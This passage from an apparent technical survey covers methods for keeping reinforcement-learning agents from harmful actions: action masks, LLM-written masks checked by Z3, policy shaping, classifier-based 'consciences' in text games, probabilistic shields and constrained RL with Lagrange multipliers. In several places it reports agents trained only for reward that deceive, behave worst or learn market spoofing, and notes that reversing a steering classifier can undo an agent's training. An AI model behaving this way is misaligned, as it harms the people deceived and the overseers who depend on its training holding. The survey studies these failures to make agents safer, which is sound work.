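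$$\frac H4\,\min\{T,\,d-1\}.$$

With 16 features and 10 steps, the worst-case loss over a long run therefore lies between 37.5 and 160. The two bounds grow in the same way, so in the worst case no algorithm can do much better than optimism. If the agent must also learn the rewards and the effects of actions, then under some technical conditions learning the mask adds to the usual loss rather than multiplying it.

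Worst cases can be misleading, as Reboul and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a problem in which one unknown action at the start leads to a reward of 10. Some of the other actions lead to a safe chain of states worth 8, and at the end of the chain the agent can test actions with the same features as those at the start. A failed test at the start forgoes 10 in reward, but one at the end of the chain forgoes only 2, because the agent has already collected the 8. The optimistic agent keeps testing at the start and never uses the chain, because it estimates that every untested starting action is worth 10.

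Their alternative, called λ-planning, looks for the cheapest place to run a test. It chooses the plan with the lowest price per test:

$$\text{price}=\frac{\text{best total that could still be possible}-\text{reward collected before the test}}{\text{probability of reaching a test}}.$$

The price is 10 at the start of the chain and (10 − 8)/1 = 2 at the end. The agent takes only actions known to be valid until it reaches the test.

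In 1,000 small random problems, the two methods performed almost equally when the agent started with no information. When it started with the mask of a similar task, both did much better, and λ-planning did best except with very few features. This is plausible because planning an efficient test requires some actions the agent already knows to be valid.

This measure includes lost reward but not harm. In the chain, the agent still tries the invalid actions, but later. That is fine when the result is a design that fails in simulation, but a harmful action is just as harmful at the end of an episode.

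### Masks written by a language model

A language model can propose a mask before the agent has tried anything. In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees and LLMs*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a description of a task and a list of the possible actions. GPT-5 divided the task into subtasks and wrote two masks for each, one for approaching an object and one for using it. For example, an agent that has to open a door may turn or move forward until it is next to the door, and then it may turn or operate the door.

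GPT-5 also wrote logical formulas that determine when each subtask is complete and when the agent is close enough to the object. The solver Z3 searched for situations where the formulas would fail. In one task, GPT-5 had defined the first subtask as complete when the door was open. Z3 found that this condition became false when the agent stood in the doorway, because the game no longer reported the door's state. GPT-5 then corrected the formula.

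Agents completed the hardest task, in which they had to find a key in one of six rooms, at least 80% of the time with the masks and at most 70% of the time without them. When Potteiger and colleagues moved a navigation policy to a realistic drone simulator with random disturbances, it succeeded in 94% of episodes if it had trained with masks and 45% if it had trained with the same rewards but no masks. On a task with a robot gripper, the masks sometimes reduced the success rate, apparently because they ruled out a better way of moving the block.

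Z3 checks the conditions under which a mask applies, but not which actions the mask permits. If GPT-5 had left "pick up" out of the mask for collecting a key, the formulas could still have passed every test. In a safety mask, the list of permitted actions most needs checking. The checks also cover only 25 steps, while an episode of the hardest task can last 190, and they depend on a hand-built model of the environment.

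### Blocking too much or too little

A learned mask can allow a forbidden action or block one the agent needs. If the agent takes a forbidden action and someone or something notices, the mistake provides a new label for training the mask. Wrongly blocked actions are harder for a designer to find, as they are with a hand-written mask, because the agent never takes them and so produces no evidence of the error.

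The right threshold depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that an action is forbidden. Blocking it is the better choice when

$$p>\frac{\text{cost of blocking a permitted action}}{\text{cost of blocking a permitted action}+\text{cost of allowing a forbidden one}} .$$

If blocking an allowed action is as bad as allowing a forbidden one, the threshold is 0.5, as in Craftax. If allowing a forbidden action is 99 times worse, the mask should block any action with more than a 1% chance of being forbidden. The classifier's probabilities then have to be accurate near zero, where they are hard to check because forbidden actions are so rare.

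Zahavy and colleagues' rule keeps an action until there is strong evidence against it, as does the optimistic agent of Reboul and colleagues. This suits games, where a failed attempt does little harm. A cautious designer might reverse the rule and allow an action only when the predicted signal *plus* the margin of error is below ℓ. In the example with one state, an untried action has a prediction of 0 and a margin of 0.71, so the agent is not allowed to take it. The agent then never gathers the evidence that would reduce the margin, and the action stays blocked. A single harmless example from another source would lower the margin to 0.5 and unblock the action. A cautious mask therefore needs labels from a source outside the agent's experience, such as a simulator, a supervised trial or a record of what people have done. Srinivasan and colleagues' practice setting is one such source.

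### Labels for moral judgements

The labels in these experiments were clear-cut, such as whether a game rejected a command, a robot fell over, or a row contained two 1s. A game engine can't determine whether a sales pitch is deceptive, so people have to label examples or a model has to imitate their judgements, as in the classifiers of ethical violations used on text games.

People also disagree about which actions to forbid. Zahavy and colleagues' method can accommodate this to some extent, since the average signal doesn't have to be 0 or 1. Their example is a sentence that 90% of listeners fail to understand, which a conversational agent should avoid even though some people would follow it. If the signal records whether a rater objects to an action, then ℓ is the share of raters who may object before the agent drops it. An action that 40% of raters consider dishonest stays available if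 ℓ is 0.5, but the agent eventually drops it if ℓ is 0.1. Data can't determine the right value of ℓ, so somebody has to choose it and take responsibility for the choice.

Contested actions also take the most attempts to learn about. In the theory, the limit on how many times the agent may try an invalid action grows with 1/(*u* − ℓ)², where *u* is now the lowest average signal of any invalid action. If the gap between *u* and ℓ shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, the limit becomes 16 times as high. An agent could learn fairly quickly to avoid lies that almost everyone condemns, but it might tell a great many of the lies people disagree about before the mask removed them.

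## Lowering the probability of unwanted actions with a classifier

A classifier that imitates moral judgements often gives uncertain estimates, but a hard action mask must either allow or forbid each action. A soft action mask can instead make an action less likely the more harmful it appears, so one mistaken label doesn't completely rule out a useful action. Designers can combine the classifier's output with the agent's own preferences in several ways, which differ greatly in how well they protect against harmful actions.

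### Policy shaping from human feedback

The method began with agents that learn from a teacher. A designer could convert a teacher's "wrong" label into a negative reward, but it is hard to decide how large that reward should be. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) instead treated each label as evidence about which action is best. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes policy shaping as guidance that acts on the policy, so it is not a kind of reward shaping despite the similar name.

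Let *C* be the probability that a label is correct, and Δ the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. If several actions could be equally good, the probability that this one is among the best is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}} .$$

With *C* at 0.8, one "wrong" label lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, and a second lowers it to 0.06. The algorithm builds a second policy from the labels, multiplies it by the agent's own policy and rescales the products to sum to 1. Multiplication is the correct rule for combining independent sources of evidence, and it requires no tuning of a reward size.

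Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. They scored each agent's total reward on a scale where 0 is the result without a teacher. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while converting the labels into rewards scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping scored higher in Frogger (0.22 versus 0.05) but not in Pac-Man (0.13 versus 0.17). The agents trained on converted rewards could also get stuck in loops, like the agent that rode its bicycle in circles. The labels concerned the best move in a game, so these results don't show whether policy shaping can prevent harm.

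### An artificial conscience

Judging harm requires some moral knowledge, which researchers have taken from language models. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used a classifier to re-rank an agent's actions in three small text games. The classifier was trained on a children's comic strip about one well-behaved and one badly behaved character. They report that re-ranking balanced the task and good behaviour better than adding the classifier's score to the reward.

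Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tried a similar idea on 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s. They labelled the harmful actions in more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code, which gave them a reliable way to score their agents. Their "artificial conscience" subtracts a penalty from the Q-value of any action that a classifier flags:

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-c\cdot\mathbf 1\big[f(a)>\tau\big].$$

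Here *f* is the classifier's immorality score and τ is a threshold. The bracketed term is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The penalty *c* was 10, which in these games practically bans the action.

The formula has the same form as a strategy mask with a weight of −*c* on a harm component whose discount factor is 0. It therefore counts the harm in the next action but none of the harm that may follow.

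Hendrycks and colleagues compared the conscience with reward shaping, which subtracted 0.5 from the agent's reward for each flagged action. They also tried both methods with the true labels in place of the classifier. The immorality figures are the total severity of the harmful actions in an episode, with each action rated from 1 to 3.

| Method | Source of labels | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
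|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping | Classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Conscience | Classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Conscience with a graded penalty | Classifier | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Reward shaping | True labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Conscience | True labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The conscience reduced immorality by 39%, although the paper's text gives the figure as 64%. It did better than reward shaping, especially with the true labels, but the comparison is uneven because a penalty of 10 on the Q-value is far stronger than a penalty of 0.5 in the reward. The conscience does have the advantage of working from the first step of training, whereas an agent with a shaped reward has to commit harmful acts to learn that they are penalized. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that reward shaping can take an action's consequences into account.

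The graded penalty multiplied *c* by the classifier's score, without a threshold. It led to more harm and slower progress than the version with a threshold, probably because it also acted on meaningless differences in score. If two harmless actions score 0.05 and 0.15, their penalties are 0.5 and 1.5, and that gap can outweigh a real difference in game value. A softer mask is not always better when the classifier is uncertain.

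Much of the remaining harm came from the classifier, which was right on only 63.4% of a set of hard moral questions. It also classified each action from a short sentence such as "I open the door", with no description of the scene. In Coup, it could not have distinguished an honest claim to hold the Duke from a false one, because the sentence would be the same for both.

The claim that the conscience barely lowers performance also needs some caution, because these agents each completed less than 4% of a game on average. Human experts who finished the games had an immorality score of 14.12, and 17.2% of their rewarded actions were immoral. An agent that got further might have to give up far more points to behave well.

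### Adding a classifier to a trained agent

Later work used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games in which a player picks from a list of actions in each scene. Pan and colleagues, who created it, found that agents trained without ethical restraints scored the most points and behaved worst, as Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) recount in *AI Deception*. Pan and colleagues also trained agents with a conscience that penalised immorality, power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being.

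To avoid that training, Mujtaba and colleagues left a finished agent unchanged and combined its choices with a classifier's output as the agent played, a method they call test-time policy shaping. They trained a separate classifier for each attribute, such as deception or killing, on games they did not use for testing. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier, these receive the scene's text as well as the action.

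In each scene, the softmax function turns the agent's Q-values into probabilities. To discourage an attribute, the method reverses the sign of the classifier's scores and applies a softmax to those too, so the actions least likely to show the attribute get the highest probabilities. It then takes a weighted average:

$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a).$$

In this formula, α is the weight on the classifier, not a learning rate. When α is 0, the choice of action depends only on the agent, and when α is 1, it depends only on the classifier.

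Suppose an agent can either lie or act honestly in a scene. The agent's probabilities for these actions are (0.8, 0.2) and the classifier's are (0.1, 0.9). With α at 0.5, the averages are (0.45, 0.55), so the agent still lies almost half the time. Even if the classifier gave the lie a probability of 0, the agent would lie with probability 0.4, because averaging cannot reduce a probability below 1 − α times its original value. If the probability of lying is 0.45 in each of ten such scenes, the agent has a 0.25% chance of never lying.

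Averaging can also make a well-behaved agent worse. If the agent would lie only 1% of the time and the classifier's probability for the lie is 10%, averaging them at α = 0.5 raises the chance of a lie to 5.5%.

Mujtaba and colleagues cite Griffith and colleagues for this method, but the earlier work multiplied the probabilities. In the example, multiplication gives 0.08 for the lie and 0.18 for the honest action, or 0.31 and 0.69 after rescaling. With multiplication, a classifier probability of 0 would rule out the lie.

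The classifiers were right 88.8% of the time on average, but high accuracy is easy to reach when positive examples are rare. For killing, the data contained nearly 100 positive examples and almost 20,000 negative ones, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would have been right more than 99% of the time. The trained classifier found 94% of the killings, but its F1 score of 0.203 implies that only about one in nine of the actions it flagged involved killing. Mujtaba and colleagues deliberately favoured finding harmful actions over avoiding false alarms. That is reasonable for safety, but false alarms can still lower the agent's score.

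### The trade-off on ten games

The table shows average results on the ten test games. Points are a percentage of the maximum, and violations are again scaled so that a random agent's count is 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 98 | 102 |
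| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 92 | 104 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 | 101 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 | 50 |

Each steered agent targeted one attribute. The deception column comes from an agent steered away from deception and the killing column from another steered away from killing, so no single agent in the table achieved both 65 for deception and 50 for killing. The points and total violations are averages over all these agents.

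Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method provides "superior alignment" to earlier methods. This is true if only violations count. At α = 0.5, the steered agents committed 6 fewer violations on the random agent's scale than the agent trained with a conscience, but scored 12 fewer points. At α = 1, they scored no better than the random agent. At α = 0.2, they matched the conscience-trained agent's total violations but scored 8.5 fewer points, so training with a conscience was clearly better on these two measures.

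The agent loses points at α = 1 because a good classifier gives every action about the same score in a scene with no harmful actions. The softmax turns equal scores into equal probabilities, so the agent chooses at random instead of following its plan, even though the plan was harmless.

Hendrycks and colleagues also divided immorality by progress to measure the harm done per unit of success. The same calculation on the averages here gives 5.5 for the agent trained for points, 3.8 for the one trained with a conscience and 6.4 for the steered agents at α = 0.5. By this measure, steering made the original agent worse. Total harm usually matters more, but the ratio shows that the steered agents avoided some of it by achieving less.

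Mujtaba and colleagues also steered agents *towards* violations, and the results support this interpretation. At α = 0.2, agents steered away from violations had a total of 106 and scored 19.2 points, while agents steered towards them had a total of 108 and scored 19.3. Most of the fall from 162 therefore happened regardless of the direction of steering. Any interference may have been enough to disrupt the original agent's plan. In a game of 30 decisions, an agent that departs from its plan one time in ten completes it unchanged in only about 4% of attempts. Mixing the agent's choices with random ones at the same α would help isolate the classifier's contribution.

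The classifiers clearly affected the attribute they targeted. At α = 0.8, the deception count was 71 for agents steered away from deception and 159 for those steered towards it. The method is therefore more convincing as a way to control one kind of behaviour than to make an agent ethical in general.

Reducing one kind of harm can also increase another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to rise and fall together, but often moved in the opposite direction from deception and spying. They suggest that many scenes offer a milder violation as the alternative to a serious one, such as deceiving a guard instead of killing him. A user who steers only against deception could therefore push the agent towards violence. The method can target several attributes by averaging their classifiers, but it weights them equally, so a user can't make killing count for more than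 lying.

Being able to steer in both directions is also a security risk, because anyone who controls the classifier's direction and weight can undo the agent's training. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the conscience-trained agent towards deception at α = 0.8, its deception count rose from 98 to 162, higher than that of the agent trained only for points. They present this flexibility as useful for cases where the original training discouraged the wrong thing. Strategy masks carry the same risk, since a user can replace a negative weight on lying with a positive one.

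### Weighting actions by their probability of being safe

Probabilistic shields use multiplication, as the original form of policy shaping did, but with a probability of safety in place of a teacher's labels. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) define the shielded policy as

$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)} .$$

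The safety probabilities come from logical rules that a designer writes and from neural networks that interpret the sensors. In one driving example, the networks give an 80% chance that there is an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 90% chance of crashing if the car accelerates into one. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. If the agent would accelerate half the time without the shield, and its other actions were perfectly safe, the shield would reduce the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to about 0.22.

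Unlike averaging, this rule never makes the next action less likely to be safe, provided the safety probabilities are right. Let *x* be the safety probability of an action drawn from the original policy. The original policy picks a safe action with probability E[*x*], and the shielded policy does so with probability E[*x*²]/E[*x*]. Since E[*x*²] is never less than E[*x*]², the second probability is at least as large as the first.

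Yang and colleagues trained agents with the shield and an extra penalty for unsafe policies in two grid games and a car-racing game. With perfect sensors, these agents broke the rules 50% less often than agents without a shield and 26% less often than agents with a hard shield. In the racing game, the hard shield caused 18% more violations than no shield. The shield's sensors detected the grass but did not account for the car's momentum, so an action could pass the check and still take the car off the track.

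### Harm that builds up over several steps

In stock trading, a series of orders can be harmful even when each order is acceptable by itself. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders that it intends to cancel, so that other traders see demand that doesn't exist. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes a trader that buys shares, places several bids just below the best price, waits for others to bid the price up, then sells and cancels the bids. The same kinds of order in a different sequence can be innocent. Byrd found that an agent trained only for profit in a simulated market learned to spoof without any help.

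Byrd therefore trained a recogniser on sequences of 20 actions. Before each choice, it adds each candidate action separately to the agent's recent history and estimates the probability Θ that the resulting sequence is spoofing. The method multiplies each action's Q-value by 1 − Θ before the softmax. Byrd reports that the guided agent avoided spoofing and still made a profit, though less than it would have earned by spoofing.

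The formula has the same flaw as multiplying scores by an action mask. If spoofing has a Q-value of −2 and honest trading has a Q-value of −1, a recogniser that identifies both correctly and with certainty raises the probability of spoofing from 0.27 to 0.73. Subtracting a penalty or multiplying the probabilities would avoid this.

Even a classifier that examines past actions can't detect whether an innocent-looking step will leave the agent with only harmful options. With the true labels, the conscience of Hendrycks and colleagues still had an immorality score of 0.13, which they attribute to situations the agent couldn't avoid. An earlier decision might have kept the agent out of those situations, and a component value for harm would count the later harm at that decision. But someone has to label harm while the agent trains, and the estimate assumes that the agent will keep following its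 old policy. The classifiers of Mujtaba and colleagues needed neither the labels during training nor that assumption, and they worked on unfamiliar games.

Shields can also look several steps ahead, but this takes longer to compute. When Yang and colleagues extended theirs from one step to three in a version of Pac-Man, their normalised measure of violations fell from 0.82 to 0.57. A single evaluation of the rules took 0.01 seconds with one step and 27 seconds with four.

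Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this cost by learning the safety of a whole manoeuvre from experience. Their agent chooses among manoeuvres such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". The probability that manoeuvre *o* is safe is the product of the safety probabilities of its steps, averaged over the ways it might unfold:

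$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If each of a manoeuvre's ten steps is 95% safe, the whole manoeuvre is only about 60% safe, because the probabilities multiply. A network learns these products much as an agent learns Q-values, and the shield then weights each manoeuvre by its estimated safety. Unlike component values, these estimates stay valid when the agent changes how it chooses among manoeuvres, because the steps within each manoeuvre are fixed in advance.

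Ascari and colleagues tested the method on a simulated city map where the agent had to avoid pedestrians and involuntarily repeated its last move 30% of the time. Their method reduced violations by 75% when it learned during training and by 98% when it learned beforehand, compared with a shield that checked one step at a time. The 75% figure is fairer because learning beforehand also requires experience, and the agent may break the rules while gathering it. The estimates also stop at the end of each manoeuvre, so driving safely to an intersection with no safe way out would still count as safe.

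## Constrained reinforcement learning: setting the weight from a limit

A designer who uses a penalty, a strategy mask or a soft action mask has to choose how heavily to weight harm against reward, and the right weight is hard to guess. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on the unwanted behaviour, such as one lie every two games, and the algorithm searches for a weight that keeps the agent within that limit.

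The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds a cost, which the agent collects step by step like a reward, and a limit *d*. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy π over an episode and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected discounted cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\;J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d .$$

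A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. If it has finitely many states and actions and the designer knows how the environment works, linear programming can find the best policy, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. For larger problems, most methods turn the limits into penalties.

### From a limit to a price

The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative. It appears in a formula called the Lagrangian:

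$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\big\}.$$

The weight λ rises while the agent's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The step size η has to be small. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the exact solution for λ is always either 0 or the highest value allowed, as Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An algorithm that jumped to that solution would switch between ignoring the cost and optimizing almost nothing else.

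When the multiplier λ is fixed, the term λ*d* is the same for every policy, so the agent simply maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the value of a state under this penalised reward as $V_R-\lambda V_C$. A strategy mask with a weight of 1 on the reward and −λ on the cost component produces the same sum, so training with that mask selects the same trade-off as training with a fixed λ. A person picks the weight in a mask, whereas the constrained algorithm adjusts λ until the agent meets the limit.

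### A limit that no fixed weight can meet

Suppose an agent decides once per game whether to lie. Lying brings a reward of 5 and a cost of 1, honesty brings a reward of 4 and no cost, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.5. An agent that lies with probability *p* has an expected reward of 4 + *p* and an expected cost of *p*. The best permitted policy is therefore to lie half the time, for an average reward of 4.5.

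| λ | Total for lying | Total for honesty | Choice | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 4 | Lie | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Either | 0 or 1 | 4 or 5 |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 4 | Honest | 0 | 4 |

An agent that always takes the action with the highest total, and breaks ties by a fixed rule, can't have an expected cost of 0.5 at any λ, but λ = 1 is still the right weight. The highest value of the Lagrangian at a given λ is max(5 − λ, 4) + 0.5λ. This is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 4.5, the reward of the best permitted policy. λ = 1 is also the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is loosened, so raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the best reward by 0.1.

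However, at this weight every policy has the same total, including the one that always lies. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen even though the best weight always gives the correct optimal reward. Constrained decision processes often need a policy that randomises, unlike ordinary ones, which have an optimal policy that never does.

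The update rule gets around this by continually changing λ. With η at 0.6 and λ starting at 0, the agent lies in the first four games while λ rises to 1.2. It then plays honestly for one game, λ falls to 0.9, and from then on the agent alternates between lying and playing honestly. It lies in 52 of the first 100 games, and in half of all games in the long run. But if the designer stops training and saves the policy, the saved agent will lie either in every game or in none.

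A softmax agent would avoid the problem here. It would lie exactly half the time with λ at 1, and a λ of about 1.85 would lower its cost to 0.3. But it would also choose at random in states where one action is clearly better.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with more than one decision, in which an agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the sites, and at a site it can stay or return to the base. If the agent chooses between its two options at random each time, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

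No fixed weights on the two sites lead the agent to that policy. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base and too little at the sites. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, it stays at that site forever. If both are 1, every policy is equally good, so the weights don't favor the desired one.

### Adjusting the price while the agent acts

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to update the multipliers after training. They first train a policy that receives the multipliers as an input, like the agents that receive a strategy mask's weights. When the agent is in use, each multiplier increases while the agent falls short of the corresponding requirement and decreases while the agent does better than required, so the multiplier reflects the agent's past behavior. In the lying example, an agent that has recently lied too much faces a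 larger penalty for lying and plays honestly for a while.

They prove that, if the policy is optimal for every multiplier, the agent's long-run average costs satisfy the limits with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most η*B*²/2, where *B* is the largest gap between the cost of a single step and the limit. In the lying example *B* is 0.5, so with η at 0.6 the shortfall is at most 0.075.

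In a simulated test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The agent had no other reward to maximise, so the test doesn't show how much reward the method gives up in practice.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates a multiplier during deployment, but caps it. The cap is the largest tested value up to which the agent keeps more than 75% of the return it earns with a multiplier of 0. Some cap is sensible, because the multiplier would otherwise rise forever if no policy could meet the limit.

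A user could control a strategy mask in the same way, making the weight on lying more negative after a game with too many lies and less negative after an honest one. The proof would not apply, because it assumes the agent has the best policy for every weight, and a strategy mask provides only one round of improvement on the old policy. A simpler option in the lying example is to toss a coin before each game to choose between weights of −0.9 and −1.2.

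### Two early algorithms

Achiam and colleagues wanted to keep the agent within the limit, or close to it, throughout training. At each update, their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that differ little from the current policy and have a predicted cost within the limit. It calculates the multiplier afresh each time, so the multiplier can't lag behind. If an error puts the agent over the limit and no small update would fix this, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

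They prove that after an exact update the cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where δ limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. The term $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected change in future cost, in any state, from taking one action with the new policy before returning to the old one. With δ at 0.01, γ at 0.99 and $\epsilon_C$ at only 0.1, the cost could exceed the limit by 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the guarantee is empty at these settings.

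In experiments, CPO brought the costs of simulated robots almost exactly to the limit, while agents with an ordinary multiplier often overshot or undershot it. One of these agents, a four-legged robot, kept roughly to the limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Fixed penalties did worse. On the same task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and a penalty of 5 left the robot unable to earn any reward.

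Tessler and colleagues kept the slowly changing multiplier but put it directly into the reward. Their algorithm, reward-constrained policy optimization (RCPO), updates the critic fastest, the actor more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so the policy has time to adapt to each value of the multiplier. They proved that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit, assuming that every local minimum of the penalty is within the limit.

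The RCPO experiments used six simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque below 25% of the maximum. The table covers three of these robots, and each cell gives the torque followed by the reward.

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
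| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |

The results support the argument that no single penalty suits every task. A λ of 0.1 was too weak for the swimmer and stopped the half-cheetah from earning any reward. But RCPO finished slightly above the limit on three of the six robots. The walker was within the limit without any penalty, and RCPO reduced its reward by more than 80%.

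### Why multipliers oscillate

The usual update adds up past violations, so λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling quickly. λ therefore peaks when the cost reaches the limit, which makes the agent too cautious. λ then falls while the agent is too cautious, and the cycle starts again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this as a familiar fault in control engineering, where a controller that responds only to accumulated error tends to overshoot.

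Their remedy is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in industry:

$$\lambda=\max\big\{0,\;K_P\,e+K_I\,I+K_D\,\Delta\big\}.$$

Here *e* is the current excess over the limit, *I* is the accumulated excess, and Δ is the latest rise in cost, which counts as 0 if the cost fell. The *K*s set the strength of each term. Suppose the excess is 10, then 5, then 0. With $K_I$ at 0.1 and the other terms switched off, λ rises from 1 to 1.5 and stays there. With a proportional term added and $K_P$ at 0.2, λ goes from 3 to 2.5 to 1.5, so the weight is high when the violation is worst and falls as the agent improves. In tests by Stooke and colleagues, this greatly reduced the oscillations and violations.

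### How the methods have fared since

The plain multiplier has performed surprisingly well. Stooke and colleagues noted that simple Lagrangian methods had matched or beaten CPO in an earlier comparison. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with several kinds of robot, found Lagrangian methods the safest. Methods based on CPO were the next safest and earned high rewards, but they became less safe on complex tasks.

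The broadest recent comparison is *CRAX*, in which Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents on eight robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. They called an agent safe if its average cost after training was below 25. They did not test CPO or RCPO.

| Method | Safe in | Highest reward of any safe agent |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 12% of tasks | 2 tasks |
| Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
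| Plain multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PID multiplier | 79% | 1 |
| FOCOPS (limits each policy change, as CPO does) | 83% | 6 |
| P3O (raises the penalty after violations) | 71% | 8 |

The fixed penalty is the closest equivalent to a strategy mask chosen before training. It was safe in 88% of the easiest tasks but only 25% of the hardest, so a weight that looks adequate in simple tests may fail in harder ones. The plain multiplier was the safest method but rarely earned the most reward. Rankings by reward also depend on settings unrelated to safety. On one task, adjusting the limit on how much the policy could change in each update raised the rewards of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

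The evidence on PID is mixed. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found no consistently best way to set the multiplier. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the plain multiplier gave an average cost of 9.1 and PID gave 27.5. But they had switched off PID's derivative term and set the strengths of the other two terms to 0.0001, so this was not a full test of the method. *LOCU* (2026) found that, with several limits at once, PID was stable only within a narrow range of settings.

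Spoor and colleagues also trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers on each task and picked the best for each limit. The selected agents did about as well as those with an adjusted multiplier on some tasks, but still exceeded the limit on others. Good fixed weights therefore exist for many tasks, but finding one can take dozens of training runs.

Recent results for the two early algorithms are less favourable than the original ones. On four robot tasks, *SteinGate* (2026) found that CPO and a version of RCPO earned fairly high returns but stayed close to or above the limit during training. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) reported better results for CPO, which generally met the limit but varied around it. Both papers were promoting a new method, so their baseline results warrant some caution.

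### What a limit on expected cost leaves open

An agent can satisfy an average limit of 0.5 lies per game by telling 50 lies in one game out of 100 and none in the rest. *Saute RL* (2022) reports large differences between episodes in a simulated driving task. During training, a CPO agent had an average cost of 16.75 per episode, but one episode in ten had a cost of 53 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 73 or more. The agent with a PID multiplier had a lower average, 13.7, but one in a hundred of its episodes had a cost of at least 83.

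The limit still bounds how often single episodes can have high costs. If costs can't be negative and the expected total is at most *d*, the probability of a total of *k* or more is at most *d*/*k*. With an expected 0.5 lies per game, at most one game in ten can contain five or more lies. A designer who wants at least 99% of games to be free of lies can therefore set the limit at 0.01. This works only if the cost is an undiscounted count, because discounting makes late lies add very little to the total, as it did with distant accidents.

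Another approach, from *Saute RL*, adds the budget remaining in the current episode to the agent's state. In theory, the reward is minus infinity once the budget has run out. On the driving task, this method reduced the average cost to 0.22, with zero cost in at least 99% of episodes. But in the tests by Tomilin and colleagues, a version of the method was safe in only 25% of tasks.

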